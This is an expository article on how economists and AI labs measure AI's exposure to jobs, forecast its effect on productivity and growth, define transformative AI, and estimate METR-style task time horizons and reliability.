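*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated the 19,265 tasks in O*NET individually, which avoided the question of when a whole job is automatable. It called a task "exposed" if a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering quality, meaning that whoever received the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. A task was directly exposed if ChatGPT alone would save enough time, and exposed with software if someone could build a tool on top of the model that would.

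About 15 per cent of tasks were directly exposed. Counting tasks that needed extra software raised the share to 47 per cent when people rated the tasks and 56 per cent when GPT-4 did. Economists have since used these shares in models of economic growth.

In their most quoted results, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent in occupations with at least half. They counted a task that needed extra software as half a task. The share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed falls from 19 to 3 per cent if such tasks are excluded, and rises to as much as 49 per cent if they are counted in full.

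The ratings are less reliable than the totals suggest. The human raters knew language models well but did not know most of the jobs. They marked 15 per cent of tasks as directly exposed and GPT-4 marked 14 per cent, but the two sets of tasks were largely different. The human raters and GPT-4 agreed on 81 per cent of all tasks, compared with the roughly 75 per cent expected if both had marked tasks at random at those rates. These figures imply that GPT-4 marked only about a third of the tasks that the human raters had marked. Agreement was much better when the raters included extra software and averaged their scores over whole occupations.

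Exposure also doesn't measure whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, as Eloundou and colleagues state in their definition. For example, a lawyer might draft ten contracts a week at four hours each, until AI halves the time. If clients still want ten contracts, 20 hours of work disappear and the firm may need fewer lawyers. If lower prices raise demand to 20 contracts, she works the same 40 hours as before. If demand rises to 25, the firm has 50 hours of work and may hire someone. Her drafting is equally exposed in all three cases, but the effect on her job depends on how many contracts clients want.

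The threshold, which Eloundou and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary", treats a task that AI speeds up twofold the same as one it can do entirely. If a job's tasks all take equally long, half of them are exposed, and AI halves the time for those but saves nothing on the rest, the worker saves a quarter of the week. But a newspaper reader who saw that half of the job was exposed could easily think that half of it would disappear.

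Counting tasks means assuming that a job is the sum of the tasks on a list. Eloundou and colleagues accept that their analysis would be largely invalid if this assumption were wrong, for instance because competent work depends on unwritten skills. They also found that barbers had fairly high exposure, which they attributed to ignoring how important each task is to the occupation.

Frey and Osborne found that the risk of automation fell steeply as wages and education rose, whereas Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations were generally more exposed, especially those that involve writing and programming. Between the two studies, the technology had changed, and the question had changed from whether a machine could do the whole job to whether it could save time on parts of it.

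### Measuring what people use AI for

Exposure is a judgment about what AI could do, whereas the Anthropic Economic Index measures how people use Anthropic's Claude models. An AI classifier reads a sample of conversations and matches each one to an O*NET task, then to the occupation that usually involves that task. It also labels each conversation as automation or augmentation.

In the index's June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) defines automation as asking Claude to complete a task with little or no input from the user. This includes single instructions, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version. Augmentation covers conversations in which Anthropic judges that the user is learning, getting feedback, or working through a task with Claude in several rounds. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a person who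 asks for three rounds of changes to an email might be delegating the job or collaborating on it.

On Claude.ai, the website where people chat with the model, the split between automation and augmentation has stayed fairly even. A summary of Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues' *Anthropic Economic Index Report* (2026) gives 43 per cent automation and 57 per cent augmentation for an early sample of over four million conversations. In November 2025, Anthropic counted 45 per cent automation, down from 49 per cent in the previous report, and 52 per cent augmentation.

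Businesses that connect their own software to Claude use it for automation more than Claude.ai users do. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of these businesses' use as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. The businesses' share had dropped sharply by February 2026, which the trade publication PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified.

Whether a task looks like augmentation or automation also depends on the product a person uses. According to the June report, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article in Claude's chat products takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, which looks like augmentation. In Claude Code, a tool designed for programmers, it takes a single prompt, which looks like automation. Claude Code sessions more often run on the strongest models, but Anthropic found that users left more of the decisions to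 Claude there even when the model was the same.

Anthropic also can't conclusively identify its users' jobs. If a shopkeeper asks Claude to check a lease, the classifier will probably match the conversation to a lawyer's task. Anthropic can't tell whether she would otherwise have paid a lawyer, checked it herself or signed without checking. It also can't follow the work after the conversation ends, so it can't distinguish a translation that replaced a professional translator from one that nobody would have paid for.

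For these reasons, a conversation labelled as automation is weak evidence that AI has replaced anybody. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 regular users in 2026 and compared their answers with how they used Claude. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job security over the next year. They may be right that delegating makes them more valuable. But the survey covered only regular users, and someone who had lost a job to AI might have little reason to use Claude regularly.

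In the same survey, workers' estimates of the share of their tasks that AI could do on its own fell between two other measures. They were systematically higher than Anthropic's "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude, and lower than theoretical exposure, the share that a language model could in principle do. One likely reason the estimates exceeded observed exposure is that the survey over-represents heavy users. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year.

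### Testing the indices against employment

Exposure to AI does not seem to identify the workers whom AI replaces. The economist Gad Levanon compared two widely used exposure indices, one of them by Eloundou and colleagues, with American employment figures up to 2025. Clerical and sales employment fell sharply, while growth sped up in much of professional and managerial work, even though both indices rate much professional work as at least as exposed as clerical work. One of the indices had a correlation of +0.28 with employment growth, so the occupations it rated as more exposed tended to grow slightly faster.

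Levanon concludes that the indices "predicted the wrong casualties". This fairly criticizes people who use them as lists of endangered jobs, but Eloundou and colleagues never claimed to predict job losses. Employment can grow in an exposed occupation if AI makes its workers more productive and customers want more of their work.

Frey and Osborne's older ranking fits Levanon's pattern better. They put most office support workers, cashiers and telemarketers at high risk and most managers at low risk. The match is only weak support for their ranking, because ordinary computers were already reducing routine office work before language models existed, and a continuation of that decline would produce the same pattern.

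A combination of exposure scores may explain unemployment risk better than any single score. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) compared exposure scores with monthly records from state unemployment insurance offices. Together, the scores explained an additional 18 per cent of the variation in unemployment risk, beyond what education, skills, season and region explained. They warn that a study using only one score will misrepresent the effect of AI. Their result concerns past unemployment, though, and the same combination may not predict unemployment over the next few years.

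Measures of how people use AI seem to add information that measures of exposure lack. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) found that declines in young workers' employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where AI more often complemented workers. We would expect this pattern if the distinction between automation and augmentation, despite its flaws, captured a real difference. The lab calls its findings descriptive, and other causes could produce the same pattern. Brookings, an American research institute, notes that exposed occupations may also differ in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can work from home, and how much tariffs affect them.

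Other results are weaker. In its March paper introducing observed exposure, Anthropic (2026) found limited evidence that AI had affected employment so far. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) review mixed evidence in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. One study they cite found that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen.

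Anthropic's paper also cites an earlier attempt to identify vulnerable jobs, in which researchers classified about a quarter of American jobs as ones that employers could move abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. Frey and Osborne had modelled their method on studies of this kind.

Employment figures can also miss real changes. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles around it. Arntz and colleagues note that when offices computerised, most of the adjustment came from new tasks within occupations rather than from workers moving between them. A machine could do half the work bookkeepers did in 2025 without changing the number of bookkeepers, if employers gave the bookkeepers other work.

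## Forecasts of economic growth from AI

Published forecasts of economic growth from AI range from a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point in the annual growth rate to total growth of more than 30 per cent a year. They rest on mostly similar accounts of how machines raise output, but on different estimates of how much work AI will take over. The largest forecasts come from models in which AI can replace nearly all human labour, including research.

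### The task-based formula

Many of the lower estimates start from one multiplication:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks.

If billing accounts for 5 per cent of a hospital's costs and software makes billing a fifth cheaper, the hospital's total costs fall by 1 per cent. Hulten's theorem applies the same reasoning to a whole economy, weighting the saving on each task by the task's share of gross domestic product (GDP). The result is the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

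Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, applied the formula to the United States over ten years. He needed four inputs.

- **Exposed tasks: 20 per cent.** Acemoglu started from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, kept the tasks in which AI could do more than half of the activities, and weighted occupations by their total wages.
- **Profitable to automate: 23 per cent of those.** This comes from a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues.
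- **Saving on labour: 27 per cent.** This is the average from two experiments. ChatGPT made people 40 per cent faster at short writing tasks, and an AI assistant made customer-service staff 14 per cent faster.
- **Labour's share of costs: 0.535.** AI saves labour, and labour makes up only about half the cost of production in the industries concerned.

The first two inputs imply that AI affects 4.6 per cent of the economy, and the other two imply an average cost saving of 14.4 per cent. Multiplying these gives a TFP gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or about 0.064 percentage points a year.

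Many people still quote 0.7 per cent, from an earlier version. The abstract of the April 2024 draft, copied in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gives 0.71 per cent. That draft used a labour share of 0.57, which makes the cost saving about 15 per cent.

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 per cent is probably too high, because the experiments tested tasks with a clear measure of success. He expects smaller savings on harder tasks, such as diagnosing a patient or advising a client. He assumes a labour saving of 7 per cent for these tasks, which lowers the total to 0.53 per cent, but he calls his assumptions about them speculative.

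### Changing one input at a time

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. Each row below except the last changes one of Acemoglu's published inputs and leaves the others unchanged.

| Change | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 per cent |
| Labour saving of 36 per cent, by adding an experiment with programmers | 0.89 per cent |
| Labour saving of 40 per cent | 0.98 per cent |
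| Half of exposed tasks profitable to automate, not 23 per cent | 1.4 per cent |
| 60 per cent of tasks exposed, not 20 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| 80 per cent of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 2.3 per cent |
| 60 per cent exposed, half of them profitable, labour saving of 40 per cent, labour share of 0.57 | 6.8 per cent |

With the draft's labour share, raising the profitable share to 80 per cent gives 2.5 per cent.

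Changing the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably automate alters the forecast more than changing any other single input. Acemoglu puts this share at 23 per cent within ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024) point out in *AI and Growth* that Svanberg and colleagues calculated this figure at current costs, so using it for a decade assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues also estimate that the share would rise to about 50 per cent after ten years if costs fell by 22 per cent a year, and to about 80 per cent if they halved every year.

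Acemoglu left these projections out of his main estimate because firms also pay for programming and data, so the cost of a whole task doesn't fall as fast as the cost of chips. If the cost of computer vision fell by 10 per cent a year, which he considers fast, the share would be 30 per cent and the TFP gain about 0.9 per cent. His argument is a fair objection to assuming that costs halve every year, but it doesn't justify a main estimate in which they never fall.

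He also had to assume that a figure for computer vision applies to all AI, which he acknowledges is "not an innocuous step". A factory that wants a camera to spot faulty parts may have to pay for a purpose-built system, while an office can subscribe to a language model that already works. The share of tasks worth automating could therefore be much higher for office work. His estimate of the labour saved is also out of date, because the writing experiment used the original ChatGPT and the programming experiment used an even older model.

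### Aghion and Bunel's two methods

The last row of the table uses Aghion and Bunel's preferred inputs, which give a gain of 6.8 per cent over a decade. That is 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's estimate from the same formula. The higher exposure figure contributes a factor of three to the difference, the profitable share a factor of 2.2 and the labour saving a factor of 1.5. The labour share accounts for the small remainder.

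Raising exposure to 60 per cent is the weakest of these changes. The figure comes from a study that rated the abilities each job needs, not its tasks, and did not weight jobs by their share of GDP. Aghion and Bunel assume that weighting would make little difference. Two studies that rated tasks put exposure at 18.5 and 19.9 per cent, close to Acemoglu's figure. With 20 per cent exposure and the other inputs unchanged, Aghion and Bunel's estimate would fall to 0.23 percentage points a year. Across all the inputs they consider reasonable, the formula gives 0.07 to 1.24 points.

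In their other method, which does not use tasks, they assume that AI will raise productivity growth as much as an earlier technology did. In Europe, growth in output per hour rose from 1.8 per cent a year before the First World War to 3.1 per cent in the 1920s, when electricity spread through factories. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent in the late 1990s, with computers and the internet. These increases, 1.3 and 0.8 percentage points, are the ends of their range for AI. They attribute each increase entirely to the new technology.

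The historical comparison measures output per hour of work, which rises when firms buy more equipment, while the task formula measures only TFP. Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent gain in TFP becomes a 1.16 per cent gain in GDP once he allows for extra investment. A comparison table in *Forecasts of AI Growth Extended* (2025) gives Aghion and Bunel's forecast as a single range, 0.68 to 1.3 per cent. The lower end is the middle estimate from the formula and the upper end is from the comparison with electricity, so the range combines two methods and two definitions of productivity.

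Differences in units cause worse confusion. Acemoglu's 0.66 is a total for ten years, whereas Aghion and Bunel's nearly identical 0.68 is per year.

### Later estimates and measured productivity

More recent work with the task-based approach has mostly produced figures closer to Aghion and Bunel's. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects gains separately for 65 American industries and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. An earlier study by the same team, summarised in SUERF's *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies*, projected that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, depending on how quickly firms adopt it. The range was 0.2 to 0.8 points in Italy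 and Japan, which have smaller finance and information technology sectors. Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points from records of how people use Claude, according to *AI Economics* (2026), which notes that Anthropic used the same accounting framework as Acemoglu.

Official statistics can test some of these forecasts better than others. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) reports that American output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6 per cent a year after that. An extra 0.7 percentage points would restore the earlier pace, and economists would notice within several years, though they would still have to show that AI was the cause. Acemoglu's estimate implies an extra 0.1 points or so a year. Productivity growth varies by much more than that from year to year, so the statistics could probably never distinguish his forecast from no effect, though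 they could show that it was much too low.

Economic statistics may also miss some of the gains from AI. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) cites work by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz on benefits that national accounts record badly, such as better quality and time saved. Acemoglu raises the opposite problem, that GDP includes spending on things that make people worse off. In his rough calculation, based on social media and cyberattacks, AI could appear to raise GDP by 2 per cent while lowering welfare by 0.72 per cent. Forecast GDP growth can therefore be higher or lower than the benefit to the public.

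### Automating research and nearly all labour

Acemoglu left out AI's effect on science because he thought large scientific advances from AI were unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also left it out, and said this makes their estimate conservative. The omission matters because growth can stay higher if AI helps people find new ideas faster. When AI only makes existing work cheaper, productivity rises to a higher level, but the extra growth ends once every firm has adopted the technology.

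Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider AI that can replace human labour across most or all tasks. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130 per cent of its highest previous level, so a recovery from a slump does not count. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", and warn against high confidence in that figure.

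The argument depends on using output to build more workers, which then produce more output. Today a society can use its output to build more machines, but it can't manufacture more people to work with them, so each additional machine adds less output than the last. If AI systems and robots can do the work, society can build workers as well as machines. Suppose each machine produces enough in a year to build half of another machine, and owners reinvest 60 per cent of what their machines produce. The number of machines then grows by 30 per cent a year, before wear and tear, without any new inventions.

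Erdil and Besiroglu use real prices to estimate that the computing power to match one worker would cost about $15,000 if AI software were as efficient as the human brain. At that price, the economy in their model grows by over 30 per cent a year if society saves at least a fifth of its income, as Western countries have done in the past. The result depends heavily on the $15,000 figure, which relies on very uncertain estimates of the brain's computing power.

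Research makes the feedback stronger. In standard growth models, output depends on capital and on the stock of ideas, and investment can increase both once AI does the research. Growth keeps accelerating if

*β* + *r* > 1,

where *β* is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 per cent, and *r* is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for *r* from studies showing that new ideas are getting harder to find. So *β* has to be above 0.68. If doubling all the machines doubles output, *β* is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Each round of investment then produces a proportionally larger gain than the one before. Taken literally, output becomes infinite on a definite date, which means that something outside the model would have to stop it first.

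Forecasts of growth depend heavily on which work AI automates. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many growth models and finds that automating production is enough for a dramatic acceleration, because machines can then make more machines. Automating research alone may not be enough, since new ideas still need people to put them to use. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes explosive within six years if AI does all software research and automates 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. A forecast that "AI will automate research" could refer to any of these cases, so it needs to specify which research and what other work AI is doing at the time.

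Trammell and Korinek argue that limited natural resources need not prevent AI from greatly accelerating growth, because land and other natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income. In a simple model, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs in fixed supply. Labour and land together now receive about two-thirds of income, so technological progress of 1 per cent a year produces annual growth of 1.5 per cent. If machines replaced labour, and land, with 5 per cent of income, were the only fixed input, the same progress would produce annual growth of 20 per cent. This conclusion would be too optimistic if land or energy took a much larger share of income as they became scarce.

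### Weak links

Past experience with computers gives a reason to doubt forecasts of rapid growth from AI. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), observes that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its user, however, is not 100 million times more productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) attributes this to the fact that people still have to decide what the computer should calculate. Jones calls such tasks weak links because they limit what the whole chain of tasks can produce.

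Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this idea into a growth model. Its most important number is the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. Take an economy with two equally important tasks, done in amounts *a* and *b*. If *σ* is one half,

output = 1 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*).

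With two units of each task, output is 1. If AI provides the first task in unlimited amounts, 1/*a* falls to zero and output rises to 2, where it stays until somebody gets better at the second task.

More generally, if the tasks that AI makes unlimited now account for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2 per cent of GDP, and to cognitive work, which they assume is a third of GDP.

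| *σ* | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.75 | 6 per cent | 238 per cent |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited |

Their preferred value for *σ* is 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work raises GDP by only 18 per cent. But the result is sensitive to *σ*, which economists have to estimate from periods when machines could do much less than they can now.

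The calculation treats the set of automated tasks as fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation that spreads and speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as quickly as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The second simulation is more of a thought experiment than a forecast, because it starts with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual rate.

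Even a small share of tasks that still need people can eventually stop growth from accelerating. If 5 per cent of tasks always need a person and machines can do unlimited amounts of the rest, output at a *σ* of 0.3 rises to about 3.6 times its original level. After that, it grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year. They suggest such tasks might include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

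Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose a different weak link, the time people need to check AI's work. An AI system might draft a thousand contracts in an hour, but if a lawyer has to read each one before a client can rely on it, the firm can sell only as many as the lawyer can read. Catalini and colleagues call the argument over what counts as AGI a distraction from this limit. They also doubt that a second AI system could do the checking, because it may have the same blind spots as the first.

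*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the divide between the two groups to weak links. One critic, in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because they think automation will arrive earlier than Jones assumes. The critic and Jones disagree mainly about which tasks AI will take over and when. Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth once machines can do every task, and Erdil and Besiroglu list production bottlenecks among the reasons for caution. Forecasts of "95 per cent automation" and "full automation" imply very different long-run growth, slow in the first case and explosive in the second.

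### Farming and the choice of baseline year

More than half of England's workers once farmed. Machines have since taken over most of that work, but nobody says that farm machinery does most of the economically valuable work in England today. Machines made food cheap and people moved to other work, so farming is now a small part of the economy.

A simplified example shows how much the choice of year matters. A country has 100 workers. 60 of them farm and 40 do everything else. New machines, whose cost we can ignore, let three farmers grow as much food as 60 did. People don't want more food, so the other 57 farmers find different jobs.

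The same machines can accurately be described as doing "most" work or as seeming to do almost nothing of value, depending on whether they are measured by the old economy or the new one. Measured by the old economy, they have taken over 57 per cent of all work. In the new economy, their contribution seems tiny because food accounts for only 3 per cent of spending.

The growth rate also depends on which prices are used. At the old prices, output rises by 57 per cent, as the task formula also gives (60 per cent of the economy times a cost saving of 95 per cent). At the new prices, with food twenty times cheaper, output rises by 133 per cent, because the new prices give more weight to the work that expanded. Statistical agencies reduce this problem by updating their prices regularly, but anyone forecasting a large change over several decades still has to say which prices they mean.

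Jones and Tonetti estimate the extent of automation using a fixed list of tasks that people have always had to do in some form. Tilling the soil, for example, is one task whether a person does it by hand, with an ox or with a GPS-guided tractor. They estimate that machines did 33 per cent of these tasks in American business in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975 and 81 per cent in 2023. On this measure, machines have done most of these tasks for about fifty years, yet owners of capital received only 42 per cent of income in 2023, up from 35 per cent in 1950. The estimates of automation are rough because they come from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over and when, a step that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

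OpenAI's definition of AGI, based on "most economically valuable work", doesn't specify which year's economy to use. If AI made all of today's office work nearly free, it would meet the definition using the 2025 economy. It might not meet it using the 2045 economy, if most spending had moved to care, building and other work that still needed people. An office worker worried about her job needs the 2025 measure, but the 2045 measure is more useful for judging whether people will still earn most of the world's income.

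### Transformative AI and circular forecasts

Some researchers avoid such questions by forecasting transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. AI that made human workers far more productive could qualify, even if it didn't resemble or replace a person. This definition is therefore useful for governments that care about large changes, whatever causes them.

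Defining transformative AI by its economic effects doesn't explain those effects. In a survey after a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world GDP in one year exceeds 115 per cent of its highest previous level. The claim that transformative AI will cause rapid growth is then true by definition. If AI could do every job but world GDP grew by only 10 per cent, the AI would not count as transformative. The claim therefore gives no information about how AI affects growth, and a forecast that uses this definition is only about whether and when transformative AI will arrive.

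Trammell and Korinek's definition is less obviously circular. They call AI transformative if it makes machines a close enough substitute for labour to "drive growth on its own". By definition, then, machines can sustain growth without more workers, but the speed of growth depends on how fast machines can make other machines and how much people save. Trammell and Korinek show that growth is rapid under almost any standard assumptions. This is a substantive finding about what those assumptions imply, but it doesn't show whether AI will ever meet the definition.

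The same future can also meet one definition but not another. The industrial revolution transformed the world with growth of only a few per cent a year. If AI raised world growth to 8 per cent for several decades, the effect could easily be as profound, but growth would not reach the 15 per cent threshold, let alone Erdil and Besiroglu's 30 per cent.

A forecast avoids circularity if it defines the cause and the effect separately. The same survey did this by also asking about AGI, which it defined mainly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that superforecasters gave AGI a 13 per cent chance by 2070 and transformative AI 3.8 per cent, while experts gave them 25 and 16 per cent. If all the growth scenarios also count as AGI, these figures imply that the chance of such growth by 2070, given AGI by then, was roughly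 30 per cent for superforecasters and 64 per cent for experts. These are rough calculations from group-level answers, but they give a claim about AI's effect on growth that could turn out to be wrong.

The survey also asked for the probability that world GDP growth would pass the same 15 per cent threshold by 2100, without calling it transformative AI. Superforecasters gave 3 per cent and experts 10 per cent. Both figures are lower than those for transformative AI by 2070, which is inconsistent, because the event was the same and the deadline was thirty years later. The most likely explanation is that the term "transformative AI" made people think of powerful AI and give less weight to the growth threshold in its definition. The answers date from the winter of 2022–23, around the launch of ChatGPT, so the percentages are out of date.

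## Reliability and the length of task an AI can complete

Economic models of growth and employment usually treat a task as something a machine either can or can't do. AI systems succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so a forecast that AI will do a task needs a success rate. The best-known measure that includes one is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes with 50 per cent success, and found that the horizon of the best AI models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

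A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a skilled person, not by how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelancer would. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three engineers finish in one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time its own testers took.

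METR then tests AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them use tools and act over many steps. Each agent gets six independent runs at every task. A program scores the runs, and staff review any that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success against the logarithm of human time. The curve can be written as

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*),

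where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *k* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h* × ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)^(1/*k*).

If *k* is large, the agent completes nearly all tasks shorter than its 50 per cent horizon and almost none that are longer. If *k* is small, its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and its 80 and 99 per cent horizons are much shorter than its 50 per cent horizon.

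The table shows how the 50 per cent horizon has grown. Every row but the last comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last is METR's estimate as reported in Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
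| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide because METR has few tasks hard enough to test it. Of the 228 tasks in the set, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. In the same update, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

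### From 50 per cent to 99

The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"), gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of 12 hours at 50 per cent and 70 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures probably don't describe Astra, because they would put a flagship model released in September well behind Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon from May. Huxiu likely confused Astra with Opus 4.6, which METR had already given about 12 hours. The two figures are still realistic enough together to show how the formula works.

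The success rate is 80 per cent at 70 minutes, which is about a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours. For the curve to pass through both points, *k* has to be about 0.59. The 99 per cent horizon is then 12 hours divided by 99^(1/*k*). That divisor is about 2,270, so the horizon is about 19 seconds.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Success then halves with every additional 50 per cent horizon:

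success rate = ½^(*t* ÷ *h*).

Ord found that this model fitted METR's early data fairly well. It has only one parameter, *h*, so all the other horizons can be calculated from the 50 per cent horizon. The two models give very different results when both start from 12 hours.

| Success rate | Horizon on the logistic curve | Horizon with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 12 hours | 12 hours |
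| 80 per cent | 70 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90 per cent | 18 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99 per cent | 19 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.4 seconds | 1 minute |

With a constant failure rate, this agent would complete about 94 per cent of 70-minute tasks, but it completes only 80 per cent. So its failures on short tasks must have causes other than length. Some short tasks are hard for AI because they depend on one unusual idea, while some long ones are mostly routine. Errors in the tasks would have a similar effect, because an agent can't pass a task with a faulty scoring program, however quickly a person could do the work.

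Neither column is good evidence about 99 per cent reliability. An agent would need about 300 attempts without a failure before a tester could be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than once in a hundred, and about 3,000 for once in a thousand. METR declines to publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the answer. The 19 seconds comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. At 99.9 per cent, the same curve gives an implausibly short horizon of less than half a second of human work.

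There is also evidence that the curve has the wrong shape. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A system can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Extending the curve from 70 minutes down to 19 seconds includes the range where difficulty hardly changes.

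Even raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 per cent can change which model looks better. In METR's results from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 2 hours 53 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80 per cent, Opus's horizon was 27 minutes and the OpenAI model's was 32, so a company choosing between them would have needed to know how often it could tolerate failure.

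### How much the estimates depend on METR's choices

METR's time-horizon estimates are sensitive to the choice of tasks and to how the curve is fitted. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4, although neither model had changed. Correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting then cut recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

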